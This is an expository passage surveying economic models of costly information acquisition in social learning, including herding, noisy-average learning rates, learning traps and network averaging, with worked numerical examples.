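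De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, show that the marginal value of a little precision is zero if one action is clearly best, infinite if the agent is indifferent, and positive and finite if the best action varies smoothly with beliefs. They give the example of a person deciding whether to insure a valuable object. If she thinks a loss is unlikely and buys no cover, slightly revising her estimate of the risk has no value to her. If she is on the verge of buying cover, the value is proportional to the size of the revision. Once she is insured and can adjust the amount of cover, the value is proportional to the square of the revision.

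### How much precision agents buy

Suppose that precision r costs 0.005r² and there is no entry fee. Both the total and the marginal cost are zero at r = 0, so the terms for small purchases are about as generous as one could ask for. An agent who maximises V(r) − 0.005r² buys the following amounts:

| Public belief | Precision bought | Cost | Chance of being right | Net gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
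| 0.50 | 3.47 | 0.060 | 0.824 | 0.264 |
| 0.60 | 3.39 | 0.057 | 0.827 | 0.170 |
| 0.70 | 3.12 | 0.049 | 0.837 | 0.088 |
| 0.80 | 2.51 | 0.031 | 0.855 | 0.024 |
| 0.85 | 1.84 | 0.017 | 0.870 | 0.003 |
| 0.86 | 1.60 | 0.013 | 0.873 | 0.0001 |
| 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.870 | 0 |

The figures for beliefs below one half are the mirror image. As the belief rises from one half, precision falls slowly at first and then faster, but it stays well above zero until the cutoff, at a belief of about 0.8605. There it drops from about 1.6 to zero, and the two precisions give the agent the same payoff.

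Prices produce a similar jump. If each unit of precision has a fixed price, an agent with a public belief of 0.8 buys about 3.15 units when the price is just under 0.022, and none when the price is slightly higher. An agent with an even belief would cut her purchases gradually as the price rose. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) derive this drop to zero for two-state problems in general in *The Demand for Information*. They also find that demand is highest when the agent is most uncertain, as in the table, and that the smallest purchase costs on average more than 2.5 percent of what is at stake.

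The jump arises partly because the model assumes that the agent commits to a precision before she sees any evidence. If she could instead watch evidence arrive at a constant cost per minute and stop at any time, she would usually stop almost immediately when she was near the edge of her investment region. The amount of evidence she expects to buy would then shrink smoothly to zero at the edge. The model with a jump fits a clinical trial of fixed size or a commissioned survey better than it fits someone who reads reviews until she decides to stop.

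### Why first-order conditions can mislead

The usual way to find the best quantity is to set its marginal value equal to its marginal cost. At a public belief of 0.8, three precisions satisfy that condition: 0, about 0.22 and about 2.51. The agent's net payoff has a local minimum at 0.22, where it is slightly lower than if she acquired no information. It has local maxima at 0 and 2.51, and is higher at 2.51.

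An agent who started at zero precision and tried a little would find that it left her worse off, and might conclude that information was not worth acquiring. She would then miss the net gain of 0.024 available at a higher precision.

At a belief of 0.865, just outside the investment region, the agent does better to buy nothing. Marginal value still equals marginal cost at a precision of about 1.42, and the second-order condition for a local maximum holds there too, but the signal costs 0.0101 and is worth only 0.0092. Relying on those two conditions alone would lead to the opposite mistake, predicting a purchase where there is none. By a belief of 0.87, zero precision is the only solution left. Finding the cutoff requires comparing the total payoff from the best purchase with the payoff from copying.

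### Why buying stops although signals are unbounded

Normal signals are unbounded, so if they were free, the public belief would converge to the truth. Here buying stops when the public belief reaches about 0.86, even without an entry fee.

At a public belief of 0.99, even learning the truth for certain would be worth only 0.01 to the agent, and a signal that costs that much has a precision of about 1.41. If the crowd were wrong, a signal of that precision would lead her to go against it only about once in 1,900 times, too rarely to justify the cost.

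The quadratic cost is not essential. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* covers costs proportional to any positive power of precision, so signals are always available at arbitrarily low cost. Unless agents have a strong enough taste for unpopular actions, nobody buys a signal when beliefs are close enough to certainty. For powers above one half, the paper also proves that purchased precision has a positive minimum and that the expected number of purchases is finite.

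When precision costs less, agents keep buying it until they are more confident, and the jump at the cutoff is larger. If precision costs 0.0005r², a tenth as much as before, the cutoff moves from 0.86 to about 0.955. Just inside it, agents buy a precision of about 3.9 instead of 1.6, because a more confident agent needs stronger evidence to change her mind.

### How far the group gets

With the original cost, the first agent starts from an even belief and buys a precision of 3.47. If she adopts, the public belief rises to 0.824, which is still inside the investment region, so the second agent buys a precision of about 2.25.

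With symmetric binary signals, the second agent would have copied the first, because her own result could at most cancel the first agent's. Normally distributed results vary in strength, so she can ignore weak ones and respond to strong ones. She rejects only if her result is below about −0.19, whereas the first agent would have rejected with any result below 0.5.

Nine times in ten, the second agent makes the same choice as the first. The public belief then rises to about 0.88, beyond the cutoff, and all later agents copy. If the second agent instead rejects, observers know that she had strong evidence, so the public belief drops from 0.824 to about 0.31 and the third agent buys a signal. Across all possible sequences, the group settles on the right action about 88 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the first agent.

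An entry fee narrows the investment region because the net gain must now exceed the fee. An agent who still buys chooses the same precision as she would without the fee, since the fee is the same for any amount. With a fee of 0.02, the region shrinks to beliefs between about 0.193 and 0.807, and the smallest purchase rises to about 2.4. The first agent's action now moves the public belief to 0.824, outside the region, so no later agent buys and the group's accuracy stays at her 82 percent.

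*Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* shows that, for any experiments with a fixed fee, the expected number of purchases is at most m(1 − m) divided by the square of the fee, where m is the initial belief. An agent buys a signal only if it is worth more to her than the fee. A signal that valuable must also move the public belief by a corresponding amount on average, and the initial uncertainty limits how much the belief can move in total. For an even prior and a fee of 0.02, the limit is 625 purchases, which is very loose because agents in this example stop buying after one.

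## Predicting a number from noisy averages of past predictions

So far, agents have mostly chosen between two actions, so a small change in belief usually didn't change what they did. In many other decisions, such as how much a firm should invest, people can respond to every change in their forecast. *Social learning and costly information acquisition* (Burguet and Vives, 2000) studies decisions of this kind, in which agents predict a number and can be wrong by a little or a lot.

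The state is a normally distributed number. Agents come in very large generations, and each agent lives for one period. She predicts the state and loses the square of her error. Before predicting, she can buy a normally distributed signal of precision r at a cost C(r) that rises in proportion to r or faster. Signal errors are independent across agents. She also sees the average prediction of every earlier generation, with noise added.

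Vives gives the example of people deciding where to live before a large earthquake. One location is the safest, but nobody will know which until the earthquake happens. Each newcomer can pay for geological research and see roughly where earlier generations settled. The noise comes from people who settled without thinking about earthquakes. If firms are predicting the return on investment, the noise comes from measurement error in official statistics.

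The model needs this noise because the errors in private signals cancel out in a very large generation, so an exact average would reveal the state at once.

### How much each generation buys

Write τ for public precision. An agent who buys precision r predicts with a total precision of τ + r, so she chooses r to minimise

1/(τ + r) + C(r).

The first term is her expected squared error. If she buys anything, she stops where one more unit of precision would cost as much as it saves:

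1/(τ + r)² = C′(r).

When public precision is τ, the first small increase in an agent's private precision reduces her expected squared error at a rate of 1/τ². If this rate is no more than C′(0), the marginal cost at zero, she acquires no private precision. Agents therefore stop acquiring it once public precision reaches 1/√C′(0). If C′(0) is 0.01, they stop at a public precision of 10, where the expected squared error is 0.1.

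The first-order condition is reliable here, although it could give the wrong answer for a buyer with two actions. Precision has diminishing returns from the first unit onwards, so the condition has only one solution, which is the best purchase. As τ approaches the limit, purchases shrink smoothly to zero.

### What a generation adds to the record

An agent's prediction is a weighted average of her own signal and the public estimate. The weight on her signal is its share of her total precision, *a* = r/(τ + r). The average prediction of her generation is therefore *a* times the state, plus (1 − *a*) times the public estimate, plus noise.

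Later agents know a and the old public estimate, so they can subtract the part they already knew and divide the rest by a. This leaves the state plus noise divided by a. If the noise has precision u, each generation adds u·a² to public precision:

new τ = τ + u(r/(τ + r))².

When a generation relies heavily on its own signals, its average prediction therefore reflects those signals clearly, despite the noise. If it relies mostly on the public estimate, the average contains little new information, and the noise obscures it.

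Suppose that C(r) = 0.01r, the noise has a precision of 1 and public precision starts at 1. Each agent then buys exactly enough to bring her total precision to 10:

| Generation | Public precision at the start | Precision bought | Weight on own signal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 8.19 | 0.82 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 7.52 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 5.18 | 4.82 | 0.48 | 0.048 |
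| 100 | 9.11 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The hundredth generation predicts no better than the first. Both have an expected squared error of 0.1, and the later generation benefits from the accumulated evidence only by spending a tenth as much. This result depends on the cost being proportional to precision. If the marginal cost rises with r, early generations stop short of a total precision of 10, and later ones predict better.

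With a more accurate record, buying can stop after one generation. If the noise has a precision of 20, the first generation still buys 9 units, but its average prediction adds 20 × 0.81, or 16.2, to public precision. The second generation starts at 17.2, which is above the limit of 10 at which agents stop buying, so it buys nothing.

### Why agreement does not deter buying

The formula for public precision does not depend on what anyone predicted. The initial τ determines the first purchase, which determines the next τ, and so on down the table.

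Suppose the first ten generations' average predictions all lie close to 5 in one history and are scattered between 3 and 7 in another. The eleventh generation buys the same precision in both cases, although its public estimate may differ, because the variance of a normal belief depends on the amount and precision of the evidence, not on the values observed. With two states, early agreement could stop later generations from buying any precision.

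In *Two-Dimensional Information Acquisition in Social Learning*, Bobkova and Mass (2023) find the same kind of predetermined path when each agent divides attention between two unknowns.

The result depends on agents knowing how noisy the record is. If they were unsure, a run of similar averages would suggest that the noise was small, giving them a reason to trust the record more and buy less information. Real forecasters are often unsure, so agreement among past averages may well deter them from buying information in practice.

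### The cost of the first bit of precision

Burguet and Vives prove that public precision grows without limit if and only if C′(0) = 0. The "only if" direction follows from the stopping rule. If C′(0) is positive, agents stop acquiring information once public precision reaches a finite level, so it grows no further.

For the other direction, suppose C′(0) is zero but public precision levels off at some finite T. The first small amount of precision would reduce the loss by 1/T² per unit at almost no cost, so every generation would acquire at least some fixed positive amount. Public precision would then rise by at least a fixed amount each generation, so it could not level off.

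When agents chose between two actions, a marginal cost of zero was not enough to make them acquire information, because a weak signal would almost never have changed their choice. Here even the weakest signal improves the prediction slightly, so an agent acquires some information whenever the marginal cost of the first small amount is low enough.

It is not enough that small amounts of precision have a small total cost. At a price of 0.01 per unit, an agent can spend as little as she likes, but learning still stops, because the benefit of a small purchase eventually falls below even that small cost. (Ali (2018), in *Herding with costly information*, finds that arbitrarily cheap signals do suffice when every change in belief changes the best action, but as Bobkova and Mass point out, the signals in that model cannot become arbitrarily uninformative.)

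An entry fee also stops learning. A signal can reduce the expected loss by at most its full value, 1/τ, so with a fee of 0.05 nobody buys a signal once public precision τ passes 20, even if precision is free once the fee is paid.

Learning can be incomplete even without the noise. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a simpler version with one agent per period, in which everyone sees each prediction exactly. Each prediction then reveals the agent's signal, so public precision rises by the full precision of that signal. The condition for complete learning is still C′(0) = 0. With a cost of 0.01r, the first agent acquires 9 units of precision, public precision rises to 10, and no later agent acquires any. The same thing happened with entropy costs.

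Bikhchandani and colleagues think gathering or processing information is likely to have a positive cost in practice, and conclude that people probably do not fully learn the truth. How much that matters depends on the size of the cost. If C′(0) is 0.0001, public precision can reach 100, where the typical error is a tenth of a unit.

### How fast the public learns

If C′(0) is zero, the next question is how long learning takes. It is easiest to start with free signals of a fixed precision r. Once τ is much larger than r, the weight on an agent's own signal is roughly r/τ, so a generation adds about ur²/τ² to public precision. Treating this as a rate of growth gives

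dτ/dn = ur²/τ², so τ³ ≈ 3ur²n and τ ≈ (3ur²n)^(1/3).

Public precision therefore grows like the cube root of the number of generations n, so doubling it takes eight times as many generations. *How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?* (Vives, 1993), which studies firms that learn from market prices, finds the same rate. It gives the result as a typical error that shrinks like 1/√(n^(1/3)), and precision is one over the square of that error.

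Learning is slow because agents give their own signals less weight as the public estimate improves, so their predictions contain less new information. But learning cannot stop altogether. If public precision stopped rising, agents would give their own signals a steady weight, and their predictions would keep improving the public estimate. Less noise makes public precision higher at every date in the long run, but precision still grows in proportion to the cube root of n. Vives also finds that precision grows at the usual rate, in proportion to n, if a positive share of agents know the state perfectly. These agents ignore the public estimate, so their influence on the average does not shrink as it improves.

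Costly signals make learning slower still, because agents who rely less on their own signals also buy less precise ones. Take the quadratic cost C(r) = cr²/2, for which C′(r) = cr. For large τ, the first-order condition gives r ≈ 1/(cτ²). The weight on an agent's own signal is then about 1/(cτ³), and a generation adds about u/(c²τ⁶). The same calculation as before gives

τ ≈ (7un/c²)^(1/7).

Doubling public precision now takes 128 times as many generations. More generally, Vives reports that if the cost is proportional to r^λ, with λ above 1, public precision grows like n to the power (λ − 1)/(3λ + 1). This exponent is 1/7 for λ = 2 and 1/5 for λ = 3, and it approaches 1/3, its value for free signals, as λ increases. When λ is very large, precision is nearly free up to a certain point and prohibitively expensive beyond it, so agents have almost no choice about how much to buy.

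The next table compares these cases when public precision starts at 1 and the noise has precision 1. In the second column, each generation publishes one signal of precision 1. In the third, every agent has a free signal of that precision, but the public sees only the noisy average prediction. In the last, agents buy their signals at a cost of r²/2.

| Generations so far | Published signals | Free signals, noisy average | Bought signals, noisy average |
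|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 101 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 13.4 | 3.4 |

Whether learning is complete is a poor guide to how much people know at any realistic date. With the quadratic cost, learning is complete, but public precision is only about 9.5 after a million generations. Public precision passes 9.5 in fewer than two hundred generations with a price of 0.01 per unit of precision, even though learning then stops at a public precision of 10. The price per unit affects how much people know at realistic dates far more than the marginal cost at exactly zero precision does.

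All these rates assume that agents can tell the generations apart. Larson (2011) considers agents who see only a summary of past actions, so they cannot correct for the influence of early actions on later ones. The speed of learning depends on how quickly old actions drop out of the summary. It can be as fast as if everyone's signals were public, or as slow as the logarithm of n.

### Herding as too little weight on one's own signal

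"Herd" has to be defined differently in this model. Agents' predictions become more alike over the generations. In the example with a price of 0.01 per unit, the standard deviation of predictions within a generation falls from 0.3 in the first to about 0.09 in the hundredth. But predictions would also become more alike if everyone used information as well as possible, so similarity alone is not evidence of a problem.

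Vives (1997), in *Learning from Others*, instead defines herding as agents giving their private signals less weight than a planner would want. The planner minimises the total loss of all generations, after multiplying each generation's loss by a *discount factor* below 1 once for every period it lies in the future. A patient planner has a discount factor close to 1. The planner cannot see anyone's signal and can only tell agents how to use their own.

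Suppose, for example, that there are two generations, signals are free, and public precision, signal precision and noise precision are all 1. Without a planner, the first generation gives its own signals a weight of 0.5. A planner who cares equally about both generations would raise that weight to about 0.55. This increases the first generation's expected loss from 0.500 to 0.505 and reduces the second's from 0.444 to 0.434.

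When signals cost money, agents can also buy too little precision. Burguet and Vives compare agents' purchases with two benchmarks. In the *first best*, a planner decides both how much precision agents buy and how much weight they give their signals. In the *second best*, the planner controls only purchases, for example through taxes and subsidies, and agents make whatever predictions they like. Without a planner, agents buy less than in the first best at every level of public precision, and less than in the second best once public precision is high enough.

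The shortfall is clearest where agents stop buying. At a price of 0.01 per unit and a public precision of 10, no agent wants to buy anything. Suppose a planner makes each agent in one generation buy 1 unit. With a noise precision of 1, that generation is worse off by about 0.0009 per agent, but every later generation's expected loss falls by about 0.00008. The gains to later generations offset the buyers' loss after about eleven generations. With a discount factor of 0.98, the total discounted gain is more than four times that loss.

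Burguet and Vives prove that, whenever C′(0) is positive and the planner is patient enough, public precision has a smaller limit when agents act on their own than in either benchmark. As the discount factor approaches 1, the planner's limit goes to infinity, while the limit without a planner does not change.

In simulations that Vives reports, the relative welfare loss without a planner reaches 35 percent against the first best and 12 percent against the second best, even with a moderate discount factor such as 0.9 and a quadratic cost. Public precision in the second best is usually much closer to its level without a planner than to its first-best level. Subsidising information therefore seems to solve only a small part of the problem, because agents who buy more of it still rely too heavily on the public estimate.

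In the first best, the weight on an agent's own signal can exceed 1. For example, if the public estimate is 5 and her signal is 6, she might predict 6.2. Exaggerating makes her own prediction worse, but it helps later agents because it makes her signal larger relative to the noise in the averages they see. They know the rule, so they can correct for the exaggeration.

Vives shows that public precision is higher in the first best than without a planner, but in the long run it grows with the same power of n. Once public precision is high, making it grow faster would require agents to make much worse predictions now in return for small gains later. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) finds a similar conflict between acting well and informing others in a network of agents with private signals. The slow rate is therefore not itself a sign of herding, and the planner gains mainly by reaching higher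 precision early on.

A planner with weaker powers may achieve less. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) shows that when agents choose between two actions, no planner with a finite budget can restore efficient learning by subsidising one action and deciding what agents learn about the past.

The conclusion that people acquire too little information also assumes that they affect each other only through information. In *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) find that traders in a market, who also affect each other through prices, may acquire too much.

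### When more public information hurts

Better public information always helps the generation that receives it, but that generation then acquires less private information and relies less on what it acquires, which can harm later generations.

With the price again at 0.01 per unit and a noise precision of 20, if public precision starts at 1, the first generation buys 9 units, gives its own signals a weight of 0.9 and raises public precision by 16.2, to 17.2. If a statistics office first publishes a report that raises the starting public precision to 6, the first generation buys only 4 units and gives its own signals a weight of 0.4. It then adds only 3.2, so the second generation starts at 9.2 instead of 17.2.

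| Starting public precision | Total loss, generation 1 | Total loss, generation 2 | Total loss, generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.140 | 0.108 | 0.107 |

The losses include the cost of information. The report lowers the first generation's loss by 0.05 and raises every later generation's loss by between 0.04 and 0.05. With the report, the loss per generation never falls below 0.1, because public precision can no longer jump past 10.

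This is one of Vives's examples in different units. Vives finds that, with a discount factor of 0.98, raising the starting precision increases the total loss at every precision up to 6.1.

With this cost function, a better start can lower the next generation's public precision only if the record of past predictions is fairly accurate, with a noise precision above 5. In the earlier example, where it was 1, a better start always left the next generation better informed too. The harmful range also matters only at the beginning, because with a noise precision of 20, public precision is at least 8.75 after the first generation, wherever it started. So the example is an argument against publishing a mediocre report before anyone has done their own research, not against public information in general. A report good enough to raise the starting precision to 100 would leave every generation with an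 expected loss of 0.01.

More public information can also hurt in the second best. The planner can make agents buy precise signals but cannot stop them from giving those signals less weight as the public estimate improves. To keep adding as much new information to the record, agents would have to buy more precision, at a higher cost. In the first best, extra public information never does harm, because the planner can tell agents to keep giving their own signals the same weight.

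## Choosing what to learn about

So far, agents have mostly had to decide how much to learn, but often they must also decide what to learn about. Someone choosing health insurance, for example, can read up on how medical costs are likely to change, which matters to every buyer, or get tested for an illness that runs in her family. The test may help her more, but the next buyer learns nothing from it.

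### A shared unknown and a personal one

Bobkova and Mass adapt Burguet and Vives's model to this choice. Agents act one at a time and see every earlier prediction exactly. Each agent predicts a weighted sum of two normally distributed numbers, a shared unknown with weight 1 − w and a personal unknown with weight w. Personal unknowns are independent across agents. Each agent's loss is the square of her prediction error.

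Learning costs no money, but each agent has a limited budget of it. If her signal about the shared unknown has precision r, her signal about the personal one has precision f(r), which falls as r rises. Write τ for public precision about the shared unknown and Q for the precision of her initial belief about the personal one. She chooses r to minimise

(1 − w)²/(τ + r) + w²/(Q + f(r)).

Suppose she is learning only about herself. A little precision about the shared unknown would reduce her loss at a rate of (1 − w)²/τ². It would also cost her some personal precision, which would raise her loss at a rate of −f′(0)w²/(Q + f(0))². The two rates are equal when public precision is

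β = ((1 − w)/w) × (Q + f(0))/√(−f′(0)).

At or above β, she learns only about the personal unknown. The same reasoning at the other end of the curve gives a lower threshold,

α = ((1 − w)/w) × Q/√(−f′(R)) − R,

where R is the precision she gets if she spends her whole budget on the shared unknown. At or below α, that is what she does. Between the thresholds she splits her budget.

Take f(r) = 1 − r, so that each unit of precision about one unknown costs a unit about the other, and let Q be 1. For an agent with a personal weight of 0.2, the thresholds are 3 and 8:

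| Public precision | Precision about the shared unknown | Precision about the personal unknown | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.084 |

An agent with a personal weight of 0.6 has an upper threshold of only 4/3. Her lower threshold is negative, so she never devotes her whole budget to the shared unknown.

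### Where shared learning stops

If all agents have the same weight, public precision rises towards β but never passes it. If it starts above β, it stays where it is. In the example with a weight of 0.2, public precision never exceeds 8, even though every agent uses her whole free budget.

Learning about the shared unknown is therefore complete if and only if β is infinite, which requires f′(0) = 0. This is the last section's condition on marginal cost at zero, with lost personal knowledge as the cost. The curve f(r) = 1 − r² satisfies it. Acquiring a precision of 0.01 about the shared unknown then reduces personal precision by only 0.0001, so it is worth doing however much the public already knows.

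Bobkova and Mass doubt that the condition holds in financial markets or health insurance. It certainly fails if people learn more by concentrating on one subject than by dividing their time, because even a brief detour to another subject then noticeably reduces how much they learn.

As before, a limit on public precision matters only if the group gets near it. With f(r) = 1 − r² and a weight of 0.2, public precision eventually grows with the seventh root of the number of agents, and it is only about 42 after a million agents. If the slope of f at zero were −0.01 instead of zero, public precision would have a limit of 80, but almost no agents would notice the difference.

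Part of the delay arises because later agents see past predictions but not the signals behind them. They cannot tell whether a high prediction reflects a high signal about the shared unknown or the personal one. Making past signals visible removes this problem, but the limit stays at β. An agent's choice depends on how much the public knows, regardless of how it learned it, and at β she no longer wants to learn about the shared unknown.

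Public precision can approach its limit much faster when signals are visible. Suppose everyone has a weight of 0.2, f(r) = 1 − r and public precision starts at 1. The first three agents learn only about the shared unknown, so their predictions reveal their signals and public precision rises to 4. Later agents' predictions mix the two kinds of news. Public precision comes within 0.1 of its limit after 20 agents if signals are visible, and after about 450 if only predictions are visible.

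### Who should move first

When agents have different weights, their order can change the limit. Bobkova and Mass give an example with f(r) = 1 − r, visible signals and initial precisions of 1 for both unknowns. One agent has a personal weight of 0.2 and everyone else has 0.6.

If the agent with the low weight moves first, she spends her whole budget on the shared unknown and raises public precision to 2. The others stop learning about the shared unknown once public precision reaches 4/3, so they add nothing to it.

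Now suppose the low-weight agent moves second. The first agent faces a public precision of 1, splits her budget and buys 0.2 units of precision about the shared unknown. The low-weight agent still spends her whole budget on the shared unknown, because public precision is well below 3, and this raises public precision to 2.2. If she moves third, it reaches 2.28. Each further delay raises the total slightly, toward a limit of 2.33, so no position is best. If she never moved, public precision would stay below 4/3.

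She should wait because she will learn about the shared unknown however much is already known about it, while the others will do so only when little is known. Under entropy costs, by contrast, it was better for the agent with the lowest learning cost to go first.

A higher limit can leave an early agent worse off. When the low-weight agent moves from first place to second, her expected loss falls from 0.360 to 0.331, but the loss of the agent who now goes first rises from 0.260 to 0.333. Each later agent's loss falls by only about 0.007, so the swap reduces the group's total loss only if at least seven more agents follow.

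The advice also depends on the shape of f. Suppose an agent can have up to 0.5 units of precision about the shared unknown without giving up any personal precision, and beyond that must trade one for one. An agent with a weight of 0.6 then chooses exactly 0.5, whatever her place in the order. An agent with a weight of 0.4 chooses 0.8 if she goes first and 0.6 if she goes second. The agent with a weight of 0.4 cares more about the shared unknown and reacts to what others have learned, so she should go first.

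### Sources that need each other

In *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2020), everyone wants to know the same number, and every signal is public, so nobody has to infer signals from actions. Each agent picks one source from a fixed list, choosing the one that most reduces her uncertainty about the number. The community can still end up learning much more slowly than it could.

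Their motivating case is research on dopamine levels in people with Parkinson's disease, where a sensor may also respond to other chemicals in the brain. Call the number of interest x and the sensor's unknown bias b, and suppose the two are independent at first. Researchers can choose among three kinds of study, each with its own random error of variance 1:

- a scan, which measures 3x + b
- a calibration study, which measures b
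- a plain test, which measures x

If the variance of b is v, a scan provides precision 9/(v + 1) about x, and a plain test provides precision 1. A calibration study on its own provides none. When v is above 8, the first researcher therefore runs a plain test. Her result provides no information about b, so every later researcher faces the same choice and also runs a plain test. Liang and Mu call this a *learning trap*.

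Alternating between scans and calibration studies would be much faster. Subtracting a calibration result from a scan leaves 3x plus an error of variance 2, so each pair of studies adds 4.5 units of precision about x, or 2.25 per study. A hundred studies would add about 225 units, compared with 100 from plain tests.

However, someone has to run the calibration study first. Suppose v is 10 and the first researcher runs it. The variance of b falls to 0.91, and the second researcher's scan then provides a precision of 4.7, compared with 2 from two plain tests. The pair would do better, but the first researcher would learn nothing about x for her own use.

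If v starts just below 8, the first researcher runs a scan. The community then knows something about the sum 3x + b, which makes a calibration study useful for learning about x, and researchers alternate between scans and calibration studies from then on. A slight difference in initial uncertainty can therefore permanently determine which methods a field uses. As with the normal signals in the last section, results have no effect on what people choose to learn, so this can happen without the misleading early signals that a wrong cascade needs.

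Sources can help each other in decisions with a few possible actions too. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove that if no result from one source could change the decision by itself, seeing that source never lowers the value of another and may raise it. In their example, a source that is worthless alone raises the value of a second source by a quarter. An agent who could consult only one source would never choose the worthless one, whatever it might do for the next agent. (They explain Liang and Mu's traps by the boundaries between decisions, which seems wrong, since agents in that model choose the source that most reduces variance and have no such boundaries.)

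### When traps cannot form

Liang and Mu call a set of sources *complementary* if observing all of them often enough reveals x, but leaving any one out makes this impossible. In the example, the plain test is a complementary set by itself, and the scan and the calibration study form another. Whether traps can occur depends on how the size of these sets compares with the number of unknowns (x and all the biases).

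If every complementary set has as many sources as there are unknowns, the community eventually uses the fastest set, whatever its starting belief. If a slower set has fewer sources than there are unknowns, then (under a condition that rules out certain coincidences among the sources) some starting beliefs lead the community to use only that set forever. The plain test is a set of one source and there are two unknowns, so the community could be trapped using only that test.

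Another of their examples has two biases, b₁ and b₂, and four sources, which measure x + b₁, b₁ + b₂, b₂ and 10x + b₁ + 2b₂. Any three of them reveal x, and no two do. The first three together add precision at a hundredth of the rate of the last three. But a community that uses the first three also learns both biases, so it can correct the fourth source for them. It then finds that source far more informative about x and switches. Plain tests never lead to such a switch because they reveal nothing about b.

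Having more or better sources can therefore slow learning. Without the plain test, researchers would have to use scans and calibration studies, and would learn faster in the long run. Making the plain test worse, by giving it the same bias b as the scan, would also remove the trap.

### Getting out of a trap

A community in a trap eventually learns x. It may take arbitrarily longer than necessary, but if x never changes, the average loss over a long enough future is negligible. If x and the biases drift slowly, old results go out of date and the loss persists. With the three studies above, the long-run squared error can be about 1.5 times what it would be with the best methods.

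Larger studies are an unreliable remedy, and in the example they make the trap more likely. If each study has four times the precision, a plain test provides a precision of 4 and a scan provides 9/(v + 0.25), so researchers choose the plain test whenever v exceeds 2. Larger studies reduce the random error but leave the bias unchanged. Liang and Mu mention another case in which more precise studies do free the community from the trap.

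Letting each researcher combine several studies is more effective. A researcher who can run two studies would choose a scan and a calibration study, which together provide a precision of at least 4.5, over two plain tests, which provide 2. Liang and Mu prove that large enough batches always lead to the fastest set, although how large they must be depends on the sources. They suggest that universities achieve something similar when they judge researchers on a body of work.

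A funder can also pay for the calibration. In an earlier draft, Liang and Mu (2018) prove that if the best set has k sources, k − 1 sufficiently precise public signals at the start are enough to put the community on the right path from any initial belief. In the example, one good calibration study would be enough. However, the funder must know which biases matter, and this may be hard to judge before anyone has studied them. The draft also shows that traps persist even if researchers care slightly about their successors.

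### Averaging opinions in a network

All these agents use Bayes' rule. In *Endogenous Network Structures with Precision and Dimension Choices* (Kumar, 2025), agents follow a simpler rule, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each agent receives one signal and then repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions, using fixed weights. The agents' opinions converge to a weighted average of the original signals. The weight on an agent's signal in this average is her *influence*, which depends only on the network.

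Agents choose their precision beforehand, and each wants the final consensus to be accurate. An agent with influence π and precision r adds π²/r to the variance of the consensus, so influential agents have more reason to choose higher precision. If cost is proportional to the square root of precision, as in Kumar's examples, doubling an agent's influence raises her precision about 2.5 times. Kumar describes precision as rising less than proportionally with influence because the paper measures it as one over the standard deviation rather than the variance.

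With this cost, a planner who counted everyone's losses would make each of n agents buy n^(2/3) times as much precision as they choose themselves. In an example with four equally influential agents, each buys about 0.10 units, while the planner would choose 0.25, and each has a total loss of 3.78 instead of 3.

The shortfall in precision arises only because each agent ignores what her precision is worth to everyone else. Kumar compares this with free-riding on other people's effort, but an agent's best choice here does not depend on what the others buy. Because the weights are fixed, a poor signal from an influential agent damages the consensus however good the other signals are, so she has the same reason to improve it whatever the others do. Bayesian agents would give a poor signal less weight, and would buy less precision as the others learned more.

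Kumar also lets agents choose a topic when the unknown has several parts. If all agents have the same precision and the network differs by topic, each specialises in the topic on which she has the most influence, even if she has no special skill in it.

In another version, agents give more weight to those who chose similar topics, so the choice of topics shapes the network. Kumar finds that each agent then picks the topic that spreads influence most evenly. In an example with four agents on topics 1, 2, 2 and 3, the agent on topic 1 does best by moving to topic 3, which gives everyone an influence of a quarter. But the move leaves topic 1 without a specialist. This does no harm in the calculation because it omits the very noisy signals that agents have about topics they did not choose. Kumar includes those signals when comparing specialists with generalists on a fixed network, and there the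 group does better if everyone learns a little about every topic.

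## Agents with different costs and any kind of experiment

The models so far assume a particular kind of signal or cost, and in most of them every agent has the same cost. In practice, costs differ from person to person. One employee choosing a health plan can read the policy documents in an hour, while another would need a week and would rather copy a colleague. In *Herding with costly information*, Ali lets costs vary across agents and puts few restrictions on the experiments they can choose. The model is too general to predict how much each agent learns, but it shows which costs and which decisions lead the group to the truth.

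As before, there are two states, H and L, and each agent sees every earlier action before deciding what to buy. Each agent now has a private *cost type*, which determines what she would pay for each experiment on a fixed menu. Later agents cannot see her type, her experiment or its result.

Ali labels each result with the belief it would give someone with a 50-50 prior. A signal of accuracy 0.6 therefore has two possible results, 0.4 and 0.6.

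### Affordable information

An experiment is *affordable* if, for every budget above zero, a positive share of agents can buy it within that budget. Suppose the cost of a test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across agents. One agent in a hundred can buy it for 0.01 or less, and one in a million for a millionth or less, so the test is affordable even though it costs 0.5 on average. It would not be affordable if every agent had to pay at least 0.01. *Information is affordable* if at least one experiment on the menu is affordable.

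Even low-cost information may be too weak to change anyone's mind. *Overturning information* is affordable if, for every public belief short of certainty, some affordable experiment has a possible result strong enough to reverse that belief. A signal of accuracy 0.6 does not meet this condition, even if it is free, because it changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

### Decisions that respond to small changes

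The strength of evidence needed depends on the decision. In a responsive problem, every change in belief changes the best action. The standard example is guessing the probability of H under squared-error loss, where the best guess is the agent's belief.

Choosing one of two options is not responsive, because someone who adopts at a belief of 0.8 also adopts at 0.9. Ali calls a problem *unresponsive at certainty* if an action that is best for someone certain of the state is also best for someone who is confident but not certain. Every problem with finitely many actions has this property.

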